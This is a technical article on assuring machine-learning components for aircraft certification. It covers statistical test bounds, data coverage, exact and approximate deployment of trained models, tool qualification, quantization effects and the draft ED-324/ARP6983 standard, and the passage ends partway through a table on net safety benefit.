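On 31 March 2021, Daedalean flew the system over Florida on an experimental Cessna, with FAA researchers present. The report's summary counts 18 approaches in two flights, although its appendix lists 20. Balduzzi and colleagues, who work for Daedalean, concluded that the system had performed well and that they understood its failures. Future Transport News' *Land Safely! Daedalean's Visual Landing System* (2021) reported that the system spotted a runway outside its training set from almost 5 km away, which is more informative than a landing on a familiar runway. It also reported that a company video of the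 tests labels each runway as "trained" or "untrained". But there were too few approaches to establish a failure rate. By the 3/n rule, even 18 flawless approaches would show only that the system fails on fewer than about one in six.

For the second joint study, Cima and colleagues chose traffic detection partly because aircraft with more autonomy would need it. Like the runway detector, the traffic detector is a neural network followed by a tracker, but its output is harder to check. A runway has known coordinates and is visible to a pilot landing in clear weather, whereas another aircraft may carry no transponder, and the system is most useful when the pilot has not seen that aircraft.

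Neither agency approved a product through these projects. The FAA wanted experience to inform its policy, starting with equipment that aircraft are not required to carry. EASA (2021) concluded that the runway study had shown that neural networks were feasible in safety-critical uses, though it had earlier acknowledged that the study relied on certain assumptions and a single use case. According to Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project*, Daedalean planned to work with the avionics maker Avidyne and offer its pilot assistance as a retrofit for existing light aircraft and helicopters.

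### What a test result guarantees

The share of test images that a network gets wrong estimates its generalization error, the share it would get wrong across all the images it could receive in service. A generalization bound gives an upper limit on the gap between the two, at a chosen level of confidence.

Suppose that developers draw n test images independently from the conditions of service and keep them out of training. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, then gives

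P(|true error − measured error| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives a margin of ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). For 100,000 images, this is √(3.69 / 200,000), or about 0.0043. If a runway detector misses the runway in 2% of those images, its true miss rate lies between about 1.6% and 2.4%, with 95% confidence.

The formula applies equally to a network with ten weights and one with ten million, because the test images had no influence on the weights. But the margin shrinks slowly as the test set grows. Estimating the error rate to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 184 million images. The inequality is also conservative, because it doesn't account for how little a rate near zero varies between samples. If the detector made no mistakes on its 100,000 images, the 3/n rule would put its error rate below 0.003%.

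The same reasoning applies to reusing a test set. If developers choose 20 candidate networks before seeing any results and test them all on the same 100,000 images, the margin grows only from 0.43 percentage points for one network to 0.58 for all 20 at once. The calculation is no longer valid once they redesign candidates in response to the results, because the test images then influence the network.

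### Why bounds based on model size fail

Developers would like a similar guarantee from the training images, which are usually more plentiful. But a low training error may come from memorization. Classical theory gets around this by demanding a margin that holds for every network that training could have produced. If there are M possible networks, the margin becomes

ε = √((ln M + ln 40) / 2n).

The first layer of the cargo-hold fire detector has 409,600 weights. If the computer stores each one in 32 bits, that layer alone has 2^13,107,200 possible settings. Taking M as that number, ln M is about 9.1 million. With 100,000 training images, the margin is √(9,100,000 / 200,000), which is about 6.7, or 670 percentage points. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so the bound doesn't exclude any possible error rate. Reducing the margin to one percentage point would take about 45 billion images.

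The network may still generalize well. The bound covers even the worst of the possible networks, including those that have memorized every example, and training usually produces much better ones. Researchers have therefore developed subtler measures of complexity than the number of weights.

EASA's MLEAP project, carried out by a consortium of Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis, tried several of these. According to the summary of EASA's *MLEAP* final report (2024), some bounds were precise for moderately sized networks, but the results for deep networks were inconclusive. Some measures based on the magnitude of the weights even correlated negatively with generalization, so they could make the worse of two networks look better. To meet EASA's objective on generalization bounds (LM-04), an applicant with a large network therefore has to rely mainly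 on test images not used in training.

### Why video frames count for less

Consecutive images from an aircraft's camera are not independent, because if low sun hides the runway in one, it will almost certainly hide it in the next. A camera that records 20 images a second during the last 100 seconds of each approach would collect 100,000 images from just 50 approaches. The longer the network's errors stay correlated, the less evidence those images provide about its performance.

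| Errors stay related for | Equivalent independent images | Margin at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A single image | 100,000 | 0.4 percentage points |
| 2 seconds | 2,500 | 2.7 percentage points |
| The whole approach | 50 | 19 percentage points |

Balduzzi and colleagues estimated this duration for the runway network when they analyzed the filter that smooths its output. But errors can also be related across flights, since approaches to one airport share a runway and its surroundings. Even fifty approaches to the same runway may therefore be poor evidence of how the network will perform at another airport.

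Video also makes it easy to contaminate a test set by accident. If developers divide the frames at random, nearly every test image has an almost identical neighbor in the training set, even though no image is in both sets. Dividing the data by flight or by airport avoids this.

### From missed images to failures per flight

Safety assessments use failures per flight or per flight hour, not errors per image. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, shows how to convert one into the other. His example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. The system can also apply the brakes, but he considers only the warning.

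Because the system only backs up the pilots, a failure of the warning counts as minor, with a target of 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree, a diagram of the events that could combine to cause a failure, gives the sign detector a share of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An average flight lasts four hours, so this share is 10⁻⁴ per flight hour, a tenth of the total. An average flight passes two signs, so the detector's probability of missing a given sign can be at most 2 × 10⁻⁴.

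The detector examines 12 successive images and confirms a sign if it finds one in at least six of them. Missing the sign therefore takes seven or more missed images. If every image has the same probability p of a miss, independently of the others, the probability of missing the sign is

Σ C(12,k) pᵏ (1−p)¹²⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 7 to 12,

where C(12,k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. For p = 0.1, the term for exactly seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, and the other terms bring the total to 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that misses one image in ten would thus miss only one sign in 20,000, well within the target. The limit is about 12.4% of images.

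| Images missed | Signs missed if images are independent | Signs missed if all 12 images succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5% |
| 10% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10% |
| 12.4% | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 12.4% |
| 20% | 4 × 10⁻³ | 20% |

Pai requires a miss rate of at most 10% in testing, which leaves 2.4 percentage points before the limit. He uses half of that as the margin of error. For a 0.1% risk that the margin does not hold, Hoeffding's inequality requires at least 26,393 independent images. He notes that other methods could reduce this number, and a normal approximation would lower it to about 6,800.

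The last column of the table shows how much the result depends on the images failing independently. Pai's system must detect a sign within 85 meters while the aircraft taxis at 15.4 meters per second. Allowing three seconds for the pilot to react, plus the distance needed to brake, leaves about 1.2 seconds for all 12 images. Images taken so close together show nearly the same scene, so a bent or dirty sign looks bent or dirty in all of them. Knight and Leveson found a similar lack of independence in redundant programs. If the 12 images always succeeded or failed together, a network that missed 10% of images would have a failure rate 500 times the target.

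Pai accepts that the images are not independent, but says he uses the assumption only to set requirements, which engineers must verify on realistic sequences. This is reasonable, but it means that meeting the limit per image is not enough. The developers also have to measure how often the complete system misses a sign. By the 3/n rule, they would need about 15,000 independent encounters with signs, without a miss, to support a miss rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. That is feasible for a minor failure, but for a catastrophic one the number of encounters needed would again be too large to collect.

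The example also leaves out false alarms, which Pai says makes his requirements more optimistic than they should be. It does not cover disturbed images either, although he proposes including errors caused by disturbances in the same generalization error.

### What MLEAP could and could not measure

Generalization bounds also assume that the test images have the same distribution as the images in service, which no formula can establish. EASA also had the MLEAP project study data and robustness, using three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' instructions, finding dents and lightning damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft.

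The consortium identified more than 15 factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative, then tried academic methods and commercial tools. None of the tools could isolate the effect of even some of these factors. Most had been built for another purpose, such as measuring how similar two samples are. The experiments on speech data produced nothing useful. One fundamental reason is that measuring completeness objectively requires knowing the full range of what could occur.

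The consortium also questioned what an accuracy figure conveys. The damage detector's target of 95% did not specify how the errors would be distributed. A second inspection from another angle might find most of the missed dents if they are scattered at random, but none if they are all on one type of surface.

To assess robustness, the consortium compared statistical tests with formal methods, which use mathematical proof. One formal method translates the network's calculations into constraints and searches for an input that violates the required property. Another, abstract interpretation, passes a whole set of inputs through the network at once, using an approximation guaranteed to include every possible output. Except for networks with few inputs, most of the properties these methods can prove are local. For example, an engineer might prove that changing the brightness of one particular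 photograph by up to 5% never moves the estimated runway edge by more than a set amount, but would need a separate proof for each additional photograph. Statistical testing can sample a much wider range of conditions but proves nothing about the cases between the samples, so the consortium recommended combining the two.

Set against the objectives in EASA's Issue 02, the findings leave these gaps:

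| Objective | What MLEAP found workable | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness and representativeness of data (DM-07) | Expert assessment supported by several tools | A direct measure of either quality |
| Generalization bounds (LM-04) | Bounds for moderately sized networks | Conclusive bounds for deep networks |
| Stability of training (LM-11) | Statistical tests | Formal proof, because training is too large a computation |
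| Robustness (LM-13) | Local proofs and sampling | Proof for every input, except in small problems |

The consortium nonetheless judged that EASA's requirements on stability and robustness could be applied in practice. It was more cautious about data, where it thought existing methods covered classifiers reasonably well but transcription systems much less well.

### Counting the cells of an operating domain

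Coverage is easier to measure when a component's input is a few numbers instead of an image. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) tried to express the completeness EASA requires as a percentage. They used VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It has five inputs: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they are closest and the previous advice. Dividing these into 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 bands gives 55,296,000 cells.

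Stefani and colleagues then reduced this number in two steps. First, they used a single band each for the previous advice and the other aircraft's vertical speed, which left 192,000 cells. Next, they removed cells that could not lead to a collision. An aircraft that climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet per minute can cover about 530 feet in ten seconds, so with ten seconds left it can come within 100 feet of the other aircraft's altitude only if their altitudes differ by about 630 feet or less. They also removed cells in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically, which left 76,416 cells.

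The 1.97 million rows of data from their earlier simulations covered 2,001 of these cells, or 2.62%. The simulations had not been designed for coverage, so the low figure is no surprise, but it shows that a very large data set can be concentrated in a tiny part of the domain. The analysis also lists the missing cells, so a reviewer can ask for specific new simulations and developers can run them.

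Stefani and colleagues say that removing cells preserved every safety-relevant combination, but most of the reduction came from an earlier step, where they assumed that the other aircraft flies level. The result therefore does not cover an intruder that climbs or descends. Removing diverging aircraft is also questionable, because a wrong instruction could turn them back toward each other.

A cell counts as covered once it contains one data point, so full coverage would show only that developers had run the network at least once in every cell. Stefani and colleagues call full coverage necessary but not sufficient. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring the error rate in each cell to within one percentage point would take about 18,000 independent samples per cell, or 1.4 billion for all 76,416 cells.

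## A helicopter weight estimator: checking the training tools and the model that actually flies

Generalization bounds and coverage counts describe the trained model, not the converted copy that flies. An applicant therefore also has to account for the software that produced the model and for any difference between the two versions. Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace research center ONERA have worked through both problems with a small network that estimates a helicopter's takeoff weight.

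### From flight data to a weight

Helicopters have no sensor that measures their weight. The current estimate is the sum of the empty weight, crew, fuel and payload, and it is deliberately pessimistic. A more accurate estimate could improve terrain warnings and help operators calculate the remaining life of mechanical parts. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine-learning component, trained on data from Airbus helicopters in service, that estimates weight from flight data.

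The estimator reads 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, twice a second. Each estimate uses 25 successive readings, so the input is 350 numbers covering about 12 seconds. A long short-term memory (LSTM) network processes this sequence one step at a time, using learned "gates" to control how much of its memory it keeps at each step. This LSTM is bidirectional, so it processes the sequence both forwards and backwards. A final layer produces one number between 0 and 1, and ordinary code converts it to a weight between the helicopter's operational empty weight and its maximum takeoff weight.

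A standard LSTM suits avionics poorly because its gates need an exponential function, which is slow to compute. This model's activation functions also had no upper limit, so a value could overflow its number format. Valot and colleagues replaced both with a "clamp", which sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. This changes what the network computes, so they may have to resume training to recover the lost accuracy.

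They assumed that a safety assessment would put the estimator at Level C. Nobody can write a formula for the correct weight, so most of the requirements are statistical. The test set had 2,110 samples.

| Measure | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error, as a share of maximum takeoff weight | below 3% | 1.9% |
| Share of the variation in weight that the estimates explain (R²) | above 80% | 84.9% |
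| Mean error, upper end of the 99% confidence interval | below 3.15% | below 2% |
| R², lower end of the 99% confidence interval | above 76% | above 82.8% |

For a helicopter with a maximum takeoff weight of 5,000 kg, an error of 1.9% is 95 kg, or roughly one passenger. The confidence intervals assume independent samples, so they are too narrow if many of the takeoffs come from the same helicopter.

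A requirement on the mean error also allows an occasional large error, which could matter for a terrain warning. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of an earlier version of the estimator, which had three LSTM layers and 20 input parameters. Its mean error was 0.053 on the model's internal scale, but its largest error was 0.55, about ten times as large.

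Valot and colleagues calculated, layer by layer, limits on every intermediate value in the 2026 network. These limits cover the whole permitted range of inputs, not just a sample, and show that the chosen number formats cannot overflow. The calculation holds for any weights whose combined size stays below a fixed threshold, and the weights sit in a separate data file with a checksum. Engineers can therefore load retrained weights without changing the code, although they would still have to measure the new model's accuracy.

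### Why developers rarely qualify a training framework

The developers trained the network with a framework, a large software package that adjusts the weights and runs the model. Under DO-178C, if a tool replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output, the tool must be qualified, which means showing that it can be trusted without that check. DO-178C assigns the tool a tool qualification level (TQL), of which TQL-1 is the strictest, and its companion standard, DO-330, sets out the work for each level.

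| Software level | Tool could insert an error into the flying software | Tool could miss an error, and developers rely on it to skip other work | Tool could miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

If the developers of the weight estimator relied on the framework to produce correct model weights, they would have to qualify it to TQL-3. That would mean providing requirements, reviews and tests for a very large program that somebody else wrote and regularly changes. It is much easier to assume that the framework may have introduced errors and test the finished model.

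EASA's objective LM-03 lets the applicant choose how much credit to claim for the training environment. Credit here means any claim that something is correct because the tool did it. Under EASA's Issue 02, the applicant records how much credit it claims, and that determines how far the environment must be qualified. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the preferred approach as relying on the training environment as little as possible. An applicant that claims no credit doesn't have to qualify the environment, but it must still document that it claims none.

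EASA gave a similar rule of thumb for tools that contain AI in its September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities. A tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If an organization relies on the output in safety-related work without such a check, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. For example, a learned tool that labels images for the cargo-hold fire detector may need no qualification if people independently check every label, but it does need it if the labels go straight into the training set. According to ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), the draft of ISO 22440, on functional safety and AI, also has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

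A learned component is hard to check "fully". A reviewer can check a label completely, but 2,110 test samples cover only part of a network's behavior. A defect in the framework could produce a model that passes its tests but fails in some rare condition. The usual reply is that a framework without defects could have produced the same model, since training guarantees nothing about rare conditions. That is a good reason to concentrate on testing the model, but the testing would still be incomplete.

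Tests can also lack independence because they share code with training. Suppose the framework's data loader reads altitudes recorded in feet as if they were meters. If developers use the same loader for training and testing, the error affects both and the results look good. In flight, the avionics would supply correct altitudes to a network trained on wrong ones. A comparison that starts from data the loader has already processed would miss this error, but a test of the complete component with real sensors could reveal it.

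The estimator's test results came from the trained model, so the program that calculated them is a verification tool. It could fail to reveal an error, which at Level C would put it at TQL-5. A developer could avoid qualifying it by recalculating the averages with a separate program.

Valot and colleagues did use a qualified tool to generate the code. They drew the network in SCADE, a modeling tool for safety-critical software whose code generator is qualified under DO-330, so they could omit the detailed tests of the generated code and the separate analysis of its data and control flow.

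ISO 26262 uses a different scale for cars, the tool confidence level (TCL). Developers assess whether a tool malfunction could introduce an error into the product or leave one undetected and, if so, how likely they are to catch the error. A tool is TCL1 and needs no qualification if a malfunction could do neither, or if they would very probably catch the error. TCL2 and TCL3 apply when detection is less likely. For these, the standard recommends methods that include showing a record of successful use, assessing how the tool was developed, and testing the tool itself, and it favors the more demanding methods at the highest integrity levels.

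UL 4600 has no tool levels. Under its clause on tools, off-the-shelf components and legacy components, the safety case should identify tools that could affect safety and argue that their risk is acceptable. The three standards make different demands. DO-330 requires the most work on a tool whose output nobody checks, because it treats such a tool almost as if it were flight software. ISO 26262 can accept a good service record for a less critical function, but developers must classify even tools that turn out to be TCL1. UL 4600 prescribes no method, so the developer must persuade an assessor that the checks on a tool's output are good enough.

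EASA's scheme is less finished. Issue 02 mentions DO-330 in its section on surrogate models, which are learned substitutes for slower simulations, and says an adapted table of tool levels will follow. But it does state what an applicant must repeat when reusing an approved model. If the processor is new, the applicant can keep its evidence about the data and the training but must repeat the implementation objectives. If the development environment is new, the applicant can keep its evidence about the data but must repeat both the learning and the implementation objectives.

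### An exact copy or a close one

Valot and colleagues (2026) built their estimator for two processors already used in avionics, the NXP T1042 and the Texas Instruments TMS570, with several compilers and settings. They required the deployed model's output to match the trained model's bit for bit. Eight of nine builds did so for every input in the test set. Some of those eight used 16-bit integers, which would normally round differently from the 32-bit numbers common in training, so they were presumably compared with a model already in that format.

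The ninth build failed because its compiler used an instruction called fused multiply-add, which rounds once instead of twice. For example, a calculator that keeps three significant digits rounds 1.01 × 1.01 = 1.0201 to 1.02, and subtracting 1.02 leaves 0. A fused instruction subtracts before rounding and gives 0.0001. The fused result is more accurate but different, and the build matched once the developers disabled the instruction.

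An exact match means that the test results for the trained model also apply to the deployed one. Achieving it takes a lot of work, because the result depends on details that the model's formulas don't specify. Valot and colleagues (2025) distinguish four levels of description: the mathematical formulas, the number formats, the order of every elementary operation, and the way the hardware carries out and rounds each one. Only a description at the fourth level determines every bit of the result. ONNX, the common file format for exchanging trained models, does not fully specify even the second level, because it doesn't define what happens when a value exceeds its format's range.

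The alternative is an approximate copy that still meets every requirement, which Valot and colleagues call semantics preservation. For any single input,

|deployed − truth| ≤ |trained − truth| + |deployed − trained|.

If the trained model performs better than required, the conversion can degrade its performance by up to the difference. The earlier estimator had a mean error of 0.053 against a limit of 0.07, so the mean error stays within the limit if no deployed output differs from the trained one by more than 0.017. Valot and colleagues calculated such a margin for eight performance measures. The smallest was 0.008, for R², because the model had achieved 0.841 against a minimum of 0.83. They then measured the largest difference between trained and deployed outputs over 4,288 samples for several number formats. The first row comes from the T1042 and the others from a server.

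| Number format | Largest difference | Within 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 0.0000007 | yes |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | yes |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | yes |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | no |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | no |

Their margin for R² looks too generous. The formula uses the model's average signed error, 0.017, which is right if the conversion shifts every output by the same amount. In the worst case, the conversion moves each output further from the true value, and the formula should use the mean absolute error, 0.053. The margin then falls to about 0.003, which makes 16-bit floating point borderline. The 32-bit version on the aircraft processor would still pass by a factor of several thousand.

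A practical advantage of this method is that the engineers who port the model need only its recorded outputs and the margin, not the true helicopter weights. But the largest difference in a sample is not a proven maximum. Valot and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that EASA's objective for rerunning the test set (IMP-08) may not be enough to verify an implementation.

### How 8-bit rounding changes a decision

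Developers often round a network's weights to 8-bit integers, a step known as quantization, because using fewer bits saves memory and time. EASA's LM-06 requires the applicant to record any such change and assess its effect on the model's behavior or performance.

In an invented example, a one-layer network warns the crew when a helicopter is heavy. It multiplies each of three inputs, scaled to between 0 and 1, by its own network weight and adds the products. The warning comes on if the total is at least 0.70. The 8-bit version stores each network weight as a whole number of hundredths, from −1.28 to 1.27.

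| Input | Value | Trained weight | 8-bit weight | Trained product | 8-bit product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine power | 0.90 | 0.624 | 0.62 | 0.5616 | 0.5580 |
| Blade pitch | 0.80 | 0.414 | 0.41 | 0.3312 | 0.3280 |
| Climb rate | 0.50 | −0.376 | −0.38 | −0.1880 | −0.1900 |
| Total | | | | 0.7048 | 0.6960 |

The trained network gives the warning, but the 8-bit version does not. No network weight changed by more than 0.004, but all three changes lowered the total.

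Rounding to the nearest hundredth moves a weight by at most 0.005. With three inputs no larger than 1, the total can shift by at most 0.015, so the decision can change only when the total before rounding lies within 0.015 of the threshold. The applicant can count how many test cases fall in that band, or set the threshold at 0.685, which keeps every warning but adds some extra ones. A 16-bit format over the same range has steps 256 times finer, so the total can shift by at most about 0.00006.

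In a deep network, each layer's rounding errors carry into the next, so a limit calculated this way quickly becomes too loose to be useful, and developers have to measure the differences instead. Comparing the two versions case by case shows how many decisions changed. Average accuracy can hide these changes because newly missed warnings and newly correct ones can cancel out.

### Compilers and accelerators that a reviewer can follow

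Networks that process images need far more arithmetic than the weight estimator, and ordinary avionics processors may be too slow to run them. One option is an accelerator, a circuit that multiplies many numbers at once. A specialized compiler generates its instructions, but conventional machine-learning compilers rearrange a network so heavily that a reviewer cannot easily trace those instructions back to the model.

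Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues (2025) dealt with this problem in *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*, for an open-source accelerator that engineers can load onto a reprogrammable chip. They write that Daedalean used a similar design to run its own networks. The accelerator originally depended on TVM, a general machine-learning compiler. They consider TVM incompatible with aviation rules because its many transformations are hard to trace. TVM's developers had also stopped supporting the accelerator.

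The Airbus and ONERA team wrote a replacement that works in a few fixed steps. It converts each layer of the network into a matrix multiplication, pads the matrices with zeros to fit the hardware, cuts them into blocks of 16 by 16 numbers, and writes out the data and instructions. A reviewer can compare the intermediate result of each step with the previous one. The instructions follow a fixed template, which also makes the running time more predictable.

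They tested the compiler on LeNet-5, a five-layer network that recognizes handwritten digits. Two simulators of the accelerator gave bit-accurate results. In the more detailed simulation, the calculation took 6,358 clock cycles, or 9.8 microseconds on a chip running at 650 MHz, excluding the time to move data in and out of memory.

Faure-Gignoux and colleagues regard the match as proof that the compilation was correct. It is good evidence for this one network, but the team joined the layers by hand and did not run the result on a physical chip. The accelerator also takes its inputs and weights as 8-bit integers. Even a perfect compiler would preserve only the quantized network, so the applicant would still have to determine under LM-06 how the rounding had affected the trained network.

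## ED-324/ARP6983: how much rigor for how much risk

Valot and colleagues assumed Level C for their helicopter weight estimator, which determined how strictly they had to treat their tools and tests. Every applicant needs a rule for matching effort to risk. The industry's attempt at one for machine learning is a joint standard that EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE International calls ARP6983.

### Who writes it, and when it will appear

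The two organizations set up a joint committee in 2019, with members from industry, aviation authorities and universities. EUROCAE's web page for its half of the committee, *Artificial Intelligence*, lists chairs from Airbus and Thales. So companies that will have to follow the standard do much of the writing, as they did for DO-178C. Meanwhile, the FAA has handled early applications one at a time, beginning with a cruise-altitude adviser from Collins Aerospace.

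In August 2025 the committee writing ED-324/ARP6983 told the FAA that it hoped to publish the document in June 2026. Its slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), report about 1,800 comments from a first ballot at SAE and a second ballot planned for March 2026. EUROCAE also opened the draft to public comment in its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025).

ED-324 missed its June 2026 publication date. ELISA presented a slide that month giving the end of the year as the new date, and EUROCAE still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. EUROCAE expects the companion reports, including worked use cases, in June 2027, so the earliest applicants may have to use the standard without those examples.

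### What the objectives ask for

The draft follows the W-shaped process and, like DO-178C, consists of objectives. The applicant starts with a functional hazard assessment to establish the assurance level, which determines which objectives apply and which records the applicant must produce. According to the 2025 slides, which describe Draft 7, the number of objectives may still change.

The objectives apply to a "machine learning constituent", which is much the same as EASA's AI/ML constituent. It can contain several hardware and software items, as in a fire detector with its own processor and image-preparation code. It can also be a small part of one item, such as a weight estimator inside a larger avionics program. The new objectives don't apply to the ordinary software around the constituent, which stays under DO-178C.

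An example from military aviation shows the objectives at work. It comes from de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, in *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*. They work for Airbus Defence and Space, and they apply the draft's process to a hypothetical network that finds the receiving aircraft in a tanker's camera images during aerial refueling. They place it at Level D. One requirement develops like this:

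| Stage | Requirement |
|---|---|
| System | The detector works in clear and cloudy skies |
| Constituent | It works on sunny mornings, cloudy mornings, sunny afternoons and cloudy afternoons |
| Data | Each of these four conditions supplies 25% of the images in the training and validation sets and in two of the three test sets |
| Labels | Developers assign each image to a condition by its average brightness |

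A reviewer can follow every step, and the last one looks wrong. Average brightness may separate sun from cloud, but it can hardly separate morning from afternoon. Since the detector has to work over both sea and desert, a cloudy scene over pale sand could also be brighter than a sunny one over dark water. The data set could then contain exactly 25% of each label but far less than 25% of some real conditions. Traceability lets someone who reads the requirements closely find such an error, which a count of the labels would not reveal.

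Level D determines how carefully developers must work and what they must record, but not how well the network must perform. De Cacqueray and colleagues require a minimum score for how reliably and tightly the network draws boxes around aircraft, and they leave the number as a placeholder. Developers must derive that number from the safety assessment, as Pai did for the No Entry signs.

The committee makes a similar separation in how it treats errors. Its slides describe a deployed model as simply software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. They also describe safety in machine learning as performance at set thresholds, with some errors accepted. These statements are consistent only if "correct" means that the model meets its thresholds. A network that misses one runway in a thousand can then count as correct software, and the aircraft's designers have to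 make sure that a missed runway does no harm.

### Why the standard stops at Level C

The draft covers only models that learn offline from labeled examples and never change in service. It also has a ceiling, which the committee states on three scales:

- IDAL C. The item development assurance level is the A-to-D scale for parts of an aircraft, so the draft excludes items whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.
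- AL3. Assurance levels in this sense apply to software for air traffic management on the ground, and AL1 is the strictest.
- SWAL2. The software assurance level is another scale for ground systems, on which 1 is again the strictest.

SAE International and EUROCAE present the ceiling as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. For now, EASA keeps learned components out of Levels A and B for similar reasons.

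The testing time required supports this caution. By the 3/n rule, fifty test rigs would have to run without failure for 250 days to support the 10⁻⁵ per hour figure for a major failure condition. For a hazardous condition, at 10⁻⁷ per hour, they would need about 68 years. The ceiling therefore lies roughly where testing stops being feasible. Above it, an applicant would have to rely mostly on process evidence for a neural network, and the worth of such evidence is disputed even for hand-written software.

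The objection to the ceiling is that it is based only on the harm a component can do. An automatic landing system could save the passengers if the pilot collapses, but it needs a high assurance level because the same control over the aircraft could let it cause a crash. A ceiling on the level therefore excludes some of the functions that could save the most lives.

This objection to the ceiling is strong for functions that take control, but weaker for warnings. The ground proximity warnings that Rushby credits with saving many lives do not fly the aircraft. When a warning fails, the crew are often in the same position as if they had never had it. In Pai's example, losing the No Entry warning counts as a minor failure. Many useful functions could therefore stay below the ceiling if designers limited them to advice.

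The committee may not raise the maximum assurance level soon. It plans a second issue that covers more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, but does not promise higher assurance levels in its slides.

### A second scale for who decides

Assurance levels are based on the consequences of a component failing, while EASA's AI levels are based on how much of the decision passes from the human to the AI. mefby separates the AI levels by whether a person deals with the AI directly, who decides, and how much authority the AI has. At Level 0, no one deals with the AI directly. At Level 1, the human still decides. At Level 2, the AI can choose and carry out actions that the human can override, and at Level 3 it has full authority.

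The table applies the scale to a runway finder. The examples are invented, and the last column lists the main addition at each step.

| AI level | Meaning | Runway finder | What the step adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Background analysis | Logs the runways it saw, for engineers to study later | Analysis of safety, security and ethics, which every application needs |
| 1A | Sharpens what the human perceives | Outlines the runway on a display | Information that the pilot can understand in time |
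| 1B | Helps the human choose | Recommends landing or going around | Reasons for the advice, and protection against blind trust |
| 2A | Cooperation toward the human's goal | Flies the approach that the pilot selected | A workable override and plans for handing back control |
| 2B | Collaboration on a shared goal | Replans the approach together with the pilot | Shared awareness of the situation and two-way communication |
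| 3A | Full authority, human at a distance | Lands by itself and alerts a remote pilot if something goes wrong | Remote oversight and dependable alerts |
| 3B | Full authority, no human involved | Lands with nobody watching | An independent system that takes over the supervisor's job |

The criticality of the same runway finder depends on how it is used. If it only outlines the runway in daylight, a pilot who sees the outline drift onto a taxiway can ignore it. The failure adds to the pilot's workload and might rate as minor, or Level D. If the finder lands the aircraft, an error of a few meters near the ground could cause a crash before anyone reacted. That failure would be catastrophic, or Level A. Moving from Level D to Level A nearly triples the number of objectives for conventional software, but there is no accepted list of the extra work required for a learned runway finder above Level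 C.

Designers of conventional systems can sometimes develop a part to a lower assurance level because an independent part catches its errors. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not allow a lower level for a learned component merely because it is part of a larger system. An applicant who puts a neural network inside an automatic landing system therefore cannot count on the rest of the system to lower the network's level.

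The two scales can also vary independently. In fog, the pilot cannot see when the outline is wrong and might follow it into the ground. The finder is still at Level 1A, since the pilot makes every decision, but its criticality is much higher. Conversely, a system that adjusts the cabin lights without any human involvement would be at Level 3B but have no effect on safety.

Human supervision connects the scales, because a pilot who reliably catches errors makes them less dangerous. In a September 2026 paper, EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough and suggests that authorities ask whether the human's expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions. For example, a pilot who has two seconds to notice a wrong glide path near the ground is a weak safeguard.

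ED-324 will cover only part of this, because its first issue leaves out human factors. An applicant who met all its objectives would still have to satisfy EASA on explanations, overrides and teamwork. A separate EUROCAE report, also due at the end of 2026, will assess the human-factors concerns.

### Credit for the accidents a system prevents

EASA may have a partial answer to the complaint about lost safety benefits. According to mefby, Proposed Issue 03 contains a "net safety benefit" rule. If an applicant demonstrates that an AI system makes operations safer overall, EASA may reduce the required assurance level by one step. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or lower the level below a fixed minimum, and a dedicated EASA board would judge each case. Neither EASA's announcement of Proposed Issue 03 nor its September paper mentions the rule, so these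 details rest on mefby's summary. Proposed Issue 03 was also a draft for comment, so EASA could still change or drop the rule.

The argument for the rule is that refusing a useful system also leads to deaths, though certification has traditionally given no credit for preventing accidents. EASA accepts the factual part of this argument in its September paper, which states that some AI applications bring safety improvements that conventional methods could not achieve.

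Whether the trade is good depends on numbers that are hard to obtain. Suppose aircraft of some type crash on approach four times in every million flight hours, and a learned system would prevent half of these crashes but would also have dangerous failures of its own.

| Dangerous failures per hour | Share that end in a crash | Crashes prevented per million hours | Crashes caused per million hours | Net effect |
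|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ (limit for Level B) | All | 2 | 0.1 | 1.9 fewer |
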